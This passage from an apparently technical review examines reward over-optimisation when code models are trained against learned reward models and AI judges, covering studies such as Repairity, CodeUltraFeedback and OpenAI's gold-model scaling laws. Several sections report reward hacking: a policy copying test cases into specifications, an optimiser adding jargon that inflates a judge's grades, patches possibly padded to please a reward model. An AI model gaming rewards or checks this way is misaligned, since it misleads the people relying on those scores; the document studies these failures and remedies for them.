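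The gains on BigCodeBench and MBPP, 3.9 and 3.5 points, would be fairly convincing on the full benchmarks but much less so on 15% of them. The 0.6-point gain on Defects4J is five more bugs out of 835, too few to support a conclusion. Still, scores rose on all four benchmarks, which would be a little surprising if PPO had no effect.

The training problems also came from the same benchmarks as the test problems. The preference pairs came from a held-out validation set, but the paper's formula for the PPO stage draws problems from the whole dataset. If PPO trained on the test issues, the policy could have learned fixes specific to them.

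One experiment avoids this problem by training and testing on different benchmarks. Tang and colleagues trained a version of the model on SWE-bench Verified and tested it on all 1,140 BigCodeBench problems. It solved 32.7%, compared with 30.8% for the original model and 35.6% for the version trained on BigCodeBench itself. Training on SWE-bench Verified therefore produced about two fifths of the improvement that training on BigCodeBench did. This is modest evidence of general learning, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of PPO from that of fine-tuning.

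The starting scores are also puzzlingly different from those in *BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with Repairity and used a similar pipeline with labels from tests. *BoostAPR* reports 17.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 11.3% on Defects4J for the same original model, where Tang and colleagues had 38.2% and 64.0%. The two teams must have set the tasks up very differently, for example in how much of the relevant code they gave the model. This doesn't invalidate either team's gains, but it means that Repairity's 62.7% is weak evidence of how the model would do in a different set-up.

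*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because it was "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models had probably seen some of the official fixes in their training data. If Qwen had seen some of these fixes, PPO could have raised its score by teaching it to recall them more reliably, without making it better at repairing code.

### What Repairity shows about over-optimisation

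Taken at face value, the 15-point gain shows that the policy passed more tests when training stopped than when PPO began, so the optimisation did more good than harm. It doesn't show that the policy was at its best when training stopped. In the three-patch example, a researcher who compared only the starting model with the policy at β = 0.2 would report a 30-point gain in correct patches and would not learn that a stronger penalty gave a better policy.

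Placing Repairity on such a curve would require test scores from several points in training, plotted against the reward and the KL divergence. The main paper has no such plot, and it doesn't compare KL coefficients, which could have shown whether a stronger penalty gave a better model. The run was short and the trainable matrices were small, so the policy may not have had the opportunity to go far wrong, but the paper doesn't include the evidence to confirm this.

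Claude did not judge the final policy's patches either, so the CodeLlama reward model's 85% agreement with Claude was measured only on patches from before PPO. If Claude would have rated the later patches lower than the reward model did, the policy had started to exploit the reward model while test scores were still rising for other reasons. Having Claude compare a few hundred patches from before and after PPO would have settled this with little extra work.

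Tests also cover only one of the judge's four criteria. Tang and colleagues report test results, compilation rates and similarity to the official fix, but did not measure whether the patches became faster, easier to read or smaller. The policy could have learned to pad its patches with comments that CodeLlama rewards, and none of the published numbers would have changed. This gap is odd because the judge was meant to distinguish excellent repairs from ones that merely work.

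The paper lacks several comparisons that would show what Claude's judgements contributed. It has no version trained with PPO on test results and none trained on human preferences, so it can't show whether Claude's judgements are better or worse than either. A run with shuffled preference labels would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training itself. The comparison that would take the least compute is best-of-n selection, with the same reward model choosing among the fine-tuned model's repairs.

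Kadam's results suggest that this last comparison is a demanding one. In a test of 66 techniques for improving the quality of generated code, only one beat best-of-n selection on its main target by more than the 95% interval, which is about what chance alone would produce. Most of the 66 had looked better than a single attempt by the original model. The result doesn't carry over directly to Repairity, because the techniques aimed at readability, speed and security more than at passing tests. A trained policy also has the advantage of needing only one attempt per problem. But Repairity reports a gain over a single attempt by the starting model, which is the easier standard to meet.

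Masud and colleagues list Repairity among systems at risk of reward hacking and of "calibration drift", in which a learned reward gradually stops matching what it is meant to predict. They offer no evidence that either happened. They recommend that researchers report how closely the learned reward's ranking of outputs agrees with the ranking from test results, and check during training whether reward rises while accuracy does not. Tang and colleagues released their scripts, results and checkpoints, so other researchers could already run some of these checks, but no replication seems to have appeared.

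### Apple's earlier study of API calls

In *Applying RLAIF for Code Generation with API-usage in Lightweight LLMs*, Dutta, Mahinder and colleagues (2024) trained lightweight language models to write short Python scripts that call the right machine-learning model from Hugging Face, an online library of models. They avoided running the scripts during training because each one downloads a model, loads it into memory and runs it, and doing this thousands of times would have been impractical.

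They therefore asked GPT-3.5 eight yes-or-no questions about each script, on the theory that answering such questions is easier for a language model than writing the code. Five were about whether the script works, imports what it needs, calls the right functions, is free of bugs and does enough to accomplish the task. The other three were about indentation, quotation marks and duplicate parameters. A script's score was the share of questions that GPT-3.5 answered yes.

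The formula is easy to inspect, but it may score one answer backwards. The last prompt asks whether the code "uses duplicate parameters in a function". A yes describes a fault, yet it raises the script's score, unless the worked examples in the prompt reversed its meaning. The equal weights are also questionable, because correct quotation marks add as much to the score as being able to do the job.

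The fine-tuned model wrote two scripts for each instruction, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring one as accepted and the other as rejected. With only nine possible scores, ties must have been common, but the paper doesn't explain how they were handled. The researchers then trained a reward model to tell accepted scripts from rejected ones and used its output as the reward for PPO. Both the policy and the reward model were versions of GPT-2-large, which has 780 million parameters and was already old and small in 2024.

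PPO raised the share of scripts that ran without an error from 23.4% to 27.9%. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters reached 26.9%. The researchers held back about 900 instructions for testing, so the 4.5-point gain is a little over two standard errors, assuming the two models' results are independent. They did not search over training settings, so they are less likely to have picked a lucky run.

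Running without an error is a weak standard, since a script can run and do the wrong thing. The measure of whether the scripts called the correct function barely rose, from 73.0% to 73.6%. PPO seems to have helped mostly with scripts that were internally inconsistent. In the paper's example, the fine-tuned model uses a variable it never defined, and the model trained with PPO defines it first. GPT-3.5 could plausibly spot such a mistake by reading the script, so the judge suited this task. As with Repairity, there is no plot of reward against an independent measure. The study shows that a judge's answers can improve a small, weak model, but not how far the improvement would continue.

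### Tuning on judgements without a reward model

In CodeUltraFeedback, the judge's ratings changed the policy directly. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method for which Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. DPO applies that formula in reverse and treats the policy being trained as the best one for some unknown reward. The gap between that reward for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l to the same problem is then

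β log[π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log[π(l) / π₀(l)]

The unknown constant is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting this gap into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss that depends only on the policy's own probabilities, so developers can train on the pairs as in ordinary fine-tuning. For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer ten times as likely as it was and the rejected answer a tenth as likely. The gap is then 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46, which corresponds to a 61% chance that the judge prefers the first answer to the second. Further training on this pair still pushes the two probabilities apart.

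DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute. It has no separate reward model that could predict the judge's preferences wrongly, but it still learns from the judge's own mistakes. It also learns from a fixed set of answers, so training never produces new kinds of answer for the judge to assess.

Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024), in *CodeUltraFeedback*, collected 10,000 programming instructions and four answers to each from a pool of 14 language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the answers from 1 to 5 on one of five qualities: following the instruction, explaining the code, efficiency, readability or style. It did not rate correctness. The researchers then fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B-Instruct on solutions written by GPT-4, and afterwards applied DPO using pairs of the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers.

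They tested the models on 500 instructions kept out of the tuning and on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had also judged the training data, and GPT-4 Turbo separately graded the answers to the 500 instructions from 1 to 10.

| Version of the model | GPT-3.5 Turbo's grade | GPT-4 Turbo's grade | HumanEval, solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.00 | 4.72 | 37.9% |
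| Fine-tuned | 6.51 | 5.84 | 51.2% |
| DPO only | 7.15 | 5.08 | 42.3% |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 7.36 | 5.85 | 43.1% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in the DPO stage. With DPO, the training judge's grade rose by 0.85 points, the other judge's grade didn't change, and the share of HumanEval problems solved fell by 8 percentage points. On a harder version of HumanEval with more tests, the share fell similarly, from 45.6% to 36.7%. The final model still does better than the original on every measure, as Weyssow and colleagues stress, but the fine-tuning accounts for that. DPO reversed more than half of the HumanEval gain from fine-tuning.

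This looks like over-optimisation, but the evidence is limited. There are results for only two versions of the model, with none in between, and 8 points on HumanEval is about 13 problems. DPO applied to the original model, without the fine-tuning, improved all three measures. Part of the fall may also be due to forgetting, since further training can erode a skill the model has just learned.

But the judge's behaviour offers an explanation. When the researchers had both judges grade solutions to the HumanEval problems, GPT-4 gave clearly higher grades to the ones that passed the tests, while GPT-3.5 graded passing and failing solutions much alike. Training a policy on GPT-3.5's preferences therefore did little to favour correct code. This failure can't have come from a reward model, because the study didn't use one.

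GPT-4's flat grades could mean that the policy learned only GPT-3.5's preferences, or that GPT-4 missed a real improvement. Two of the paper's authors graded 100 answers by hand, and their grades agreed better with GPT-3.5's than with GPT-4's on most of the five qualities, which gives some support to the second reading. On readability, the agreement with GPT-3.5, corrected for chance, was 0.83 for one author and 0.91 for the other, against 0.48 and 0.43 with GPT-4. However, all 100 answers came from the final model, so the hand grades can't show whether people would have preferred them to the fine-tuned model's answers, which would have required a blind comparison of the two.

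Watching the loss during training may not catch such problems. After a few epochs the model ranked every training pair correctly, but the gap between preferred and rejected answers kept growing. Weyssow and colleagues still trained for five epochs because the results improved, and they concluded that accuracy on the preference pairs may be a poor guide to which version of a model to keep.

### Later work that combines judges with other checks

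Later researchers who used language-model judges in the reward for code have mostly queried them during training and combined them with a mechanical check. *CCrepairBench* (2025) deals with C++ programs that fail to compile. Compiling alone is a poor reward because a model can achieve it with a trivial change, such as deleting the line that caused the error. A large language model therefore classifies each repair that compiles into one of four categories, according to whether it preserves the program's intended behaviour. The researchers compared the judge's classifications with those of a panel of software engineers and concluded that the judge was a reliable substitute for the panel.

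*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) included a computed code-quality score in its reward instead of an AI judgement, but it carried out the check that Repairity lacks. It trained the model with GRPO, which compares each output with others for the same problem and so needs no value function. Experts who did not know which model had written the code confirmed that its quality had improved. The model also did at least as well on correctness as one trained without the quality score.

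Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Nearly three in ten of the reported gains came with no information about correctness.

*AuXSpec* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on what language-model judges and tests add to each other. It trained a model to write both programs and specifications, which are executable statements of what a program's output must satisfy. The reward combined test cases with judges, and the researchers removed each in turn.

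Without the judges, the model learned to copy the given test cases into the specification, which then passed those cases but did not cover any other input. The training reward kept rising, but the model's score on the project's own test set peaked at around step 100 and then fell, because the model was over-optimising the test-based reward. Without the test cases, the judges accepted programs that the tests would have rejected, and the model's ability to write correct programs improved only slowly.

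## Experiments that measure over-optimisation against a known standard

The *AuXSpec* researchers could see their model's score peak at around step 100 because they had tests that they did not use in training. Chat answers and summaries have no such tests, and tracking their quality throughout training would take many thousands of human comparisons. In 2022, three researchers at OpenAI avoided the need for these comparisons by using a model's scores as the standard of quality.

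### A gold model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth, calling it the gold reward model. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to ordinary written instructions, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against one proxy at a time, scoring its answers with both the proxy and the gold model as optimisation proceeded.

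A model supplied every label in this study, so it has the structure of AI feedback, although Gao and colleagues presented it as a study of RLHF. The gold model is both the judge and the definition of quality, so the judge is never wrong, and any damage comes from the proxy copying the gold model imperfectly. Gao and colleagues name the judge's perfect accuracy as the study's main limitation, because real labels can also differ from what people want. A language model that judges patches makes mistakes of its own, which the gold-model experiments leave out.

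### Reading the curves

To measure how far a policy had moved from the starting model, the researchers used d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n selection, the divergence depends only on the number of samples. It is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. The mean gold score R followed one formula for best-of-n selection and another for PPO:

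best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

The scale sets the starting model's score to 0 and the standard deviation of gold scores to 1. The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains diminish. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The PPO curve peaks at e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

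With invented coefficients of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the PPO formula gives these scores:

| KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.90 (peak) |
| 64 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 0.00 |

The policy achieves more than half of its best gain within the first unit of divergence. The decline after the peak is gradual, and the policy still has three quarters of its best gain at a divergence of 64, more than three times the divergence at the peak. Stopping somewhat late therefore loses little of the gain, but a run that goes on long enough loses all of it, while the proxy score keeps rising throughout.

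Results for individual questions are much less regular than the averages. Gao and colleagues give the example of a 12-million-parameter proxy selecting answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" It selected "A sponge" from 10 samples, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. It selected an answer about tornadoes from 100 samples, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. It selected an answer about potholes from 30,000 samples, with a gold score slightly above the sponge's. A developer who inspects only a few outputs could easily miss the trend or see one that isn't there.

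The researchers chose these formulas to summarise the data after trying several. The PPO formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. But the researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Independent, light-tailed noise can't explain why the gold score falls because, as in the case Kwa and colleagues analysed, it doesn't turn a rise in quality into a fall. For example, when quality and noise are both normally distributed, the share of the proxy's gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance, or 75% if the noise has a third of the variance of quality. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from the proxy's failures on answers unlike those it trained on. On their reading, noise mainly lowers α, and these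 failures account for β.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. For PPO, α stayed nearly constant as the number of parameters grew, while β fell smoothly. Small changes in β have a large effect. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the best gold score from 0.90 to 1.55.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the data helped much less than adding new comparisons. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different ones lowered it to 0.655.

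In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the effect of data more exactly. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. About a third of their prompts concerned coding. As they raised the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

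They also prove an upper limit on the gain in an idealised case, where the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The limit arises because the best of N random draws from a normal distribution lies at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the data can't identify anything better than the best of those. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, 500 times as much data raises the limit by less than 40%. Allowing a divergence much above log(pM) adds risk without any gain that the data can support.

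That budget does not transfer directly to PPO, because Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. In the OpenAI experiments, PPO used far more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement. PPO's changes accumulate from step to step, whereas best-of-n selection stays close to what the starting model would write. A divergence of 10 is heavy optimisation for best-of-n selection but may be light for PPO. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold scores were more alike than at equal divergence, and PPO's eventually peaked higher.

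The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

The least expected result is that changing the strength of the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of most runs. When they varied it, a stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect was like that of stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

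### Remedies tested with a gold model

Early stopping and a strong KL penalty can both preserve a policy's gains, but neither raises its peak performance, and a developer needs an independent measure to find that peak. Other remedies are meant to make the reward model harder to exploit.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of a reward model on the same verdicts. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and in the order of the training data. The way a developer combines their scores can change which patch ranks higher. Suppose four copies give a bad patch 2.0 and the fifth gives it 0.2, while all five give a sound patch 1.5. Averaging the scores puts the bad patch ahead, 1.64 to 1.5. Taking the lowest score puts the sound patch ahead, 1.5 to 0.2. Subtracting half the variance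 among the copies from the average also puts the sound patch ahead, 1.5 to 1.38.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules on a chat model with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Under best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples, the gold score never declined with the lowest-score rule or the variance rule, but it did decline with the plain average when the labels were noisy. For proxies with 44 million parameters, the ensembles' final gold scores were higher than a single reward model's by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy.

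Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. Over 3,000 steps, the two cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it. To avoid the decline with a single reward model, the researchers needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The penalty is therefore more useful than the OpenAI results suggest when it supplements a more robust reward.

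An ensemble protects only against errors on which its members disagree. If a judge consistently prefers patches with confident explanations, all five copies will learn that preference from its verdicts, and the lowest of their scores will still be too high. Ensemble members can also share errors that the labels didn't contain. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Eisenstein and others in which a policy over-optimised all the members at once.

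Their own method estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. After training, it approximates the range of weights that would have fitted the verdicts about as well, and calculates how much an answer's score varies across that range. The reward is the usual score minus a multiple of this uncertainty, so unfamiliar answers lose the most. In an extreme example of what the penalty is meant to catch, an over-optimised policy was asked to name a company that gives back to the community and kept repeating phrases such as "ensure compliance" and "ensure integrity". The proxy scored this at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9. In best-of-n experiments, the gold score of the answers chosen by an ordinary reward model fell when the number of samples was large. The uncertainty penalty gave considerably better results, and applying it to each member of an ensemble worked better than an ensemble alone.

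The extra layer that outputs a reward model's score starts with random values, and training it can distort what the rest of the model has already learned about text. To limit this, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, also kept the original output layer and trained the model to go on generating the preferred answers while it learned to score them. Accuracy was 79.8% against 73.4% on a benchmark of unfamiliar answers, but only 73.2% against 72.1% on answers like those in the training data, so a standard validation set would have hidden most of the improvement.

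The difference was also large in tests with a gold model. Under best-of-n selection with up to 405 samples, the regularised reward model with 7 billion parameters reached a gold score of 1.5, while the ordinary one reached 0.5. During PPO, the ordinary model's gold score began to fall early, while the regularised model's kept rising. The regularised model also did better than an ensemble of three reward models, and it still performed well when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels. Training one regularised model takes less compute than training several ordinary ones.

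### Retraining on the policy's mistakes

Retraining the reward model works on the cause of the decline by making the policy's new outputs familiar. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to predict the effect. Suppose a developer divides the run into k equal stretches of distance and trains a new reward model for each. If every new model is as reliable around the current policy as the first was around the starting model, the policy repeats the steep early part of the curve k times:

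k × R(d/k) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the invented example, a run to a divergence of 100 ends with a gold score of 0.39. Retraining the reward model halfway raises that score to 1.78. Retraining does not reduce the losses that α reflects, because the new labels have the same noise. The prediction also assumes that α and β stay the same from one stretch to the next, which is probably optimistic. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes retraining as slowing over-optimisation, with smaller gains in each successive round.

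The nearest experiment on code gave a modest result. In *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking*, Sorokin, Sedykh and Malykh (2025) trained a reward model on correct and incorrect solutions to programming contests, then used PPO to train a code generator against it. They ran the generator's new solutions on tests and picked out those that failed despite a high score from the reward model, which are the programs an over-optimised policy would write. They then added these programs to the training data and retrained the reward model.

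In the test, each reward model chose among 10 solutions to each problem in eight programming languages. The original model's choices solved 69.9% of problems. The version retrained with the high-scoring failures solved 69.7%, and another version, retrained on self-generated examples, solved 70.9%. With roughly 1,300 problems, differences this small could be due to chance. Results also varied by language, and the version retrained on self-generated examples gained 3.5 points on C++ but lost 1.8 on Bash.

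This is weak evidence against retraining, because choosing the best of 10 is mild optimisation, with a divergence of only 1.4. A reward model's worst errors seldom appear among 10 samples, so correcting them can't help much. Retraining ought to matter most for the PPO-trained generators, but Sorokin and colleagues published no scores for them over the course of training. The labels also came from tests, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a mistaken judge.

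In these studies, a remedy counts as preventing over-optimisation if the gold score did not fall before the experiment ended. Cautious ensembles prevented it under best-of-n selection, but under PPO they also needed a small KL penalty. The regularised reward model prevented it in one pass of PPO over 20,000 training examples. Ensembles without a penalty only delayed or reduced the decline under PPO, and on present evidence retraining does the same. None of the experiments shows that a remedy would prevent over-optimisation indefinitely.

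### Results with reasoning judges

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the independent measure, and found that the PPO formula fits their results well too. A simple parabola in d fitted about as closely, so the exact formula matters less than the pattern of quality rising and then falling. Correcting for answer length didn't help, and may have made over-optimisation worse. The CodeUltraFeedback results, in which DPO raised the training judge's grades while the share of HumanEval problems solved fell, would fit the falling part of such a curve.

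Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether judges that reason before answering provide better rewards. They trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which wrote out their reasoning first while others answered immediately. The judges supplied preferences directly to a version of DPO in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories during training.

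The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did at every size, but they usually produced worse rewards. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak in the gold model's ratings. When the judge and policy had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. On a standard Elo scale, that drop means the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with the policy at step 460.

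A reasoning judge with no special training agreed with the gold model on only 60% of pairs, compared with 83% for the trained judge, yet at step 460 the policy trained against it had the higher rating, 542 against 501. Some judges saved partway through their own training also worked better as rewards than the finished, more accurate versions. A developer who chooses a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of examples may therefore choose one that trains a worse policy.

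These results may not mean that reasoning itself is harmful. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge with different algorithms, which could be the cause. The gold model also answers without reasoning, and the answer-only judges may have learned patterns specific to it. A smaller follow-up with a different judge as the standard was inconclusive. Stories also have no correct answer, whereas a judge of code can use reasoning to trace what a program does.

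*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives a more practical example, from agents that improve their own prompts. An automatic optimiser rewrote a prompt to raise a judge's grades for the agent's explanations. It added a rigid preamble full of technical terms that the judge graded highly, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% without any improvement in substance. No model's weights changed, so over-optimisation can happen without reinforcement learning. The researchers had also tuned the judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

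### From chat answers to patches

The rise and fall probably carries over to patches, because it has appeared with several training methods and many sizes of reward model, and nothing in the explanation is specific to chat. However, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that coefficients fitted to a synthetic gold model do not apply directly to work such as code review.

Model size suggests that a patch reward model would withstand more optimisation than these proxies did. Many of the proxies had fewer than 100 million parameters, and larger ones peak later. Repairity's reward model had 7 billion. But it may have been trained on very little data. If the preference pairs came from 15% of all four benchmarks, with three pairs per problem, there were only about 1,550, fewer than the OpenAI reward models needed to begin learning anything. CodeLlama evidently learned from fewer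 pairs than those models needed, since it agreed with Claude on 85% of pairs, but such a small dataset would leave out many kinds of patch.

One wrong character can break a patch, whereas a slightly worse chat answer is usually still useful. The limit that Aouad and colleagues prove relies on a normal distribution, which poorly describes patches that either work or don't. Gains in correctness also stop, as in the three-patch example, once the policy reliably solves the issues it can solve.

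Code suits this kind of research well because held-out tests can take the place of the gold model. Researchers should count the patches that pass every test. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that the share of tests a program passes is a poor guide to its progress towards full correctness, and that training on that share did not reliably improve on a pass-or-fail reward. A patch that passes every test can still be faulty, as with the named-tuple bug in Django, but the tests' mistakes have a different source from the judge's.

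No one seems to have published such a curve for a patch reward model trained on AI judgements, although it would be cheap to produce. Researchers could save 20 versions of a policy during PPO and have each version write one patch for each of 500 held-out issues. Scoring all 10,000 patches with the reward model, the original judge and the tests would help to show whether the reward model or the judge caused any decline. At the prices Gerek and colleagues paid, the judge's scoring would cost about $175, including a checklist for every issue.

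## Tests of how well language models and reward models judge patches

That experiment would measure the judge's errors on the policy's own patches. In most published tests, which are easier to run, researchers give judges and reward models a fixed set of programs already known to be right or wrong and count the correct verdicts.

### Accuracy on code with known answers

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 such test items, built from programming-contest problems. In 2,409 of them, language models wrote two repairs for a faulty program, and only one repair passed all the tests. Each of 26 judges saw the problem, the faulty program, its error message and both repairs, and chose one repair without running any code. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of repair pairs that each of a selection of judges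 judged correctly.

| Judge | All pairs | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 99.3 | 67.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 83.3 | 99.1 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.1 | 98.9 | 46.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.9 | 94.3 | 48.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 81.5 | 50.2 |
| AceCodeRM-32B (a reward model) | 51.5 | 50.4 | 50.2 |

Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs by how many top-performing judges got them right, so those judges' low scores on the hard pairs partly result from the sorting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably too weak to be one of those judges, yet its accuracy also fell, from 82% on the easy pairs to 50% on the hard ones, which is no better than guessing. A reward from such a judge would be informative for some issues and noise for others, which is not apparent from its average of 66%.

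Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge that Tang and colleagues used for Repairity, chose the right repair in 71% of the pairs in *CodeJudgeBench*. If Repairity's reward model agreed with Claude on 85% of these pairs too, and their errors were independent, the reward model would choose the right repair about 65% of the time. Claude may have done better on Repairity's own data, because the repairs in *CodeJudgeBench* came from stronger models, whose mistakes tend to be subtle. In the experiments that *Checking the Checkers* reviewed, judges that scored 81% or lower made policies worse, and only three of the 26 judges in *CodeJudgeBench* scored above that level. These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably score higher.

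Jiang and colleagues also had ten models grade answers one at a time, from 1 to 5, on problems that asked for a new program. About half of the pairs of correct and wrong answers ended in a tie, and they concluded that direct comparison works better. For training, though, a tie differs from an error because it only leaves the algorithm with nothing to choose between. QwQ-32B graded the correct answer higher in 46% of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7%. When its grades differed, they were right 86% of the time, compared with 77% when it had to pick the better answer in every pair. However, one of the ten models graded the wrong answer higher more often than the correct one.

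Contest programs are self-contained, whereas a patch can fail because of code elsewhere in the project. There is also less evidence on how well models judge real patches. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, cites four studies in which language models judge patches. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tested eight older models on 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, and even on these single functions the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, often misjudged whether the code was correct.

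### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

A judge would be most valuable for catching errors the tests miss, such as the Django fix that broke named tuples. Researchers in program repair call a patch *overfitting* if it passes the tests without properly fixing the bug. In *RePaCA*, Fuster-Peña, de-Fitero-Dominguez and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to detect such patches by reading the code before and after the change. They used reinforcement learning and gave twice as much reward for recognising an overfitting patch as for recognising a correct one, because overfitting patches were harder for the model to recognise.

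Their main test used 1,183 patches for bugs in Defects4J, 648 of them overfitting, with labels from two earlier studies. The model classified 83.1% of the patches correctly, compared with 79.7% for the best previous method that reads code without running it. The reported precision and recall imply that the model accepted 14% of the overfitting patches and rejected 20% of the correct ones.

When Fuster-Peña and colleagues tested the same kind of model on 49,694 patches from other sources, its accuracy fell to 72.7%. The previous method's accuracy fell further, to 60.5%. Most of the correct patches in the larger set are developers' own fixes from open-source projects, whereas repair tools wrote the overfitting ones, so the two groups differ in more than correctness.

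The model's explanations are less reliable than its verdicts. In one example, it correctly labelled a patch as overfitting, but its explanation objected to a "new" variable that was already in the original code. In other cases, it said that a patch fixed the bug and then labelled the patch as overfitting. Some code excerpts were also too short to tell whether the patch was overfitting.

### Reward models and the qualities they can score

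Tests of code reward models have mostly used correct and buggy solutions to short Python problems. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, May 2026) introduced a wider benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of code samples in eight programming languages, covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Many of the pairs come from existing collections in which tests, measurements or people had established the better version. Others are the code before and after a change that developers accepted on GitHub. Several language models had to agree on the purpose of each of these changes, so the answer counted as correct depends partly on their judgement.

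Of about 45 existing reward models, Athene-RM-70B had the highest average. It preferred the better version in 88% of pairs for correctness, 78% for security, 75% for readability and 67% for speed. AceCodeRM-32B, trained specifically on code, reached 74% for correctness but only 50% for security and 46% for readability. Paul and colleagues call existing models largely unusable for qualities other than correctness, which is fair to AceCodeRM-32B but too harsh on the best general-purpose models. Most models were also noticeably worse at judging correctness on real GitHub changes than on contest solutions, and patches are more like the GitHub changes.

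Paul and colleagues then trained their own reward models, Themis-RM, on more than 350,000 pairs of programs. The largest has 32 billion parameters and scored 94% for correctness, 95% for security, 88% for readability and 85% for speed. Part of its training data was collected from GitHub by the same procedure as part of the benchmark, which gave it an advantage, although the training data came from different projects and earlier dates.

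When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version only on pairs that differed in correctness, it scored 90% for correctness but 62% for readability, compared with 86% after training on all five qualities. A developer who wants readable patches therefore can't expect a reward model to learn readability from test results. Training on readability alone lowered the correctness score to 77%.

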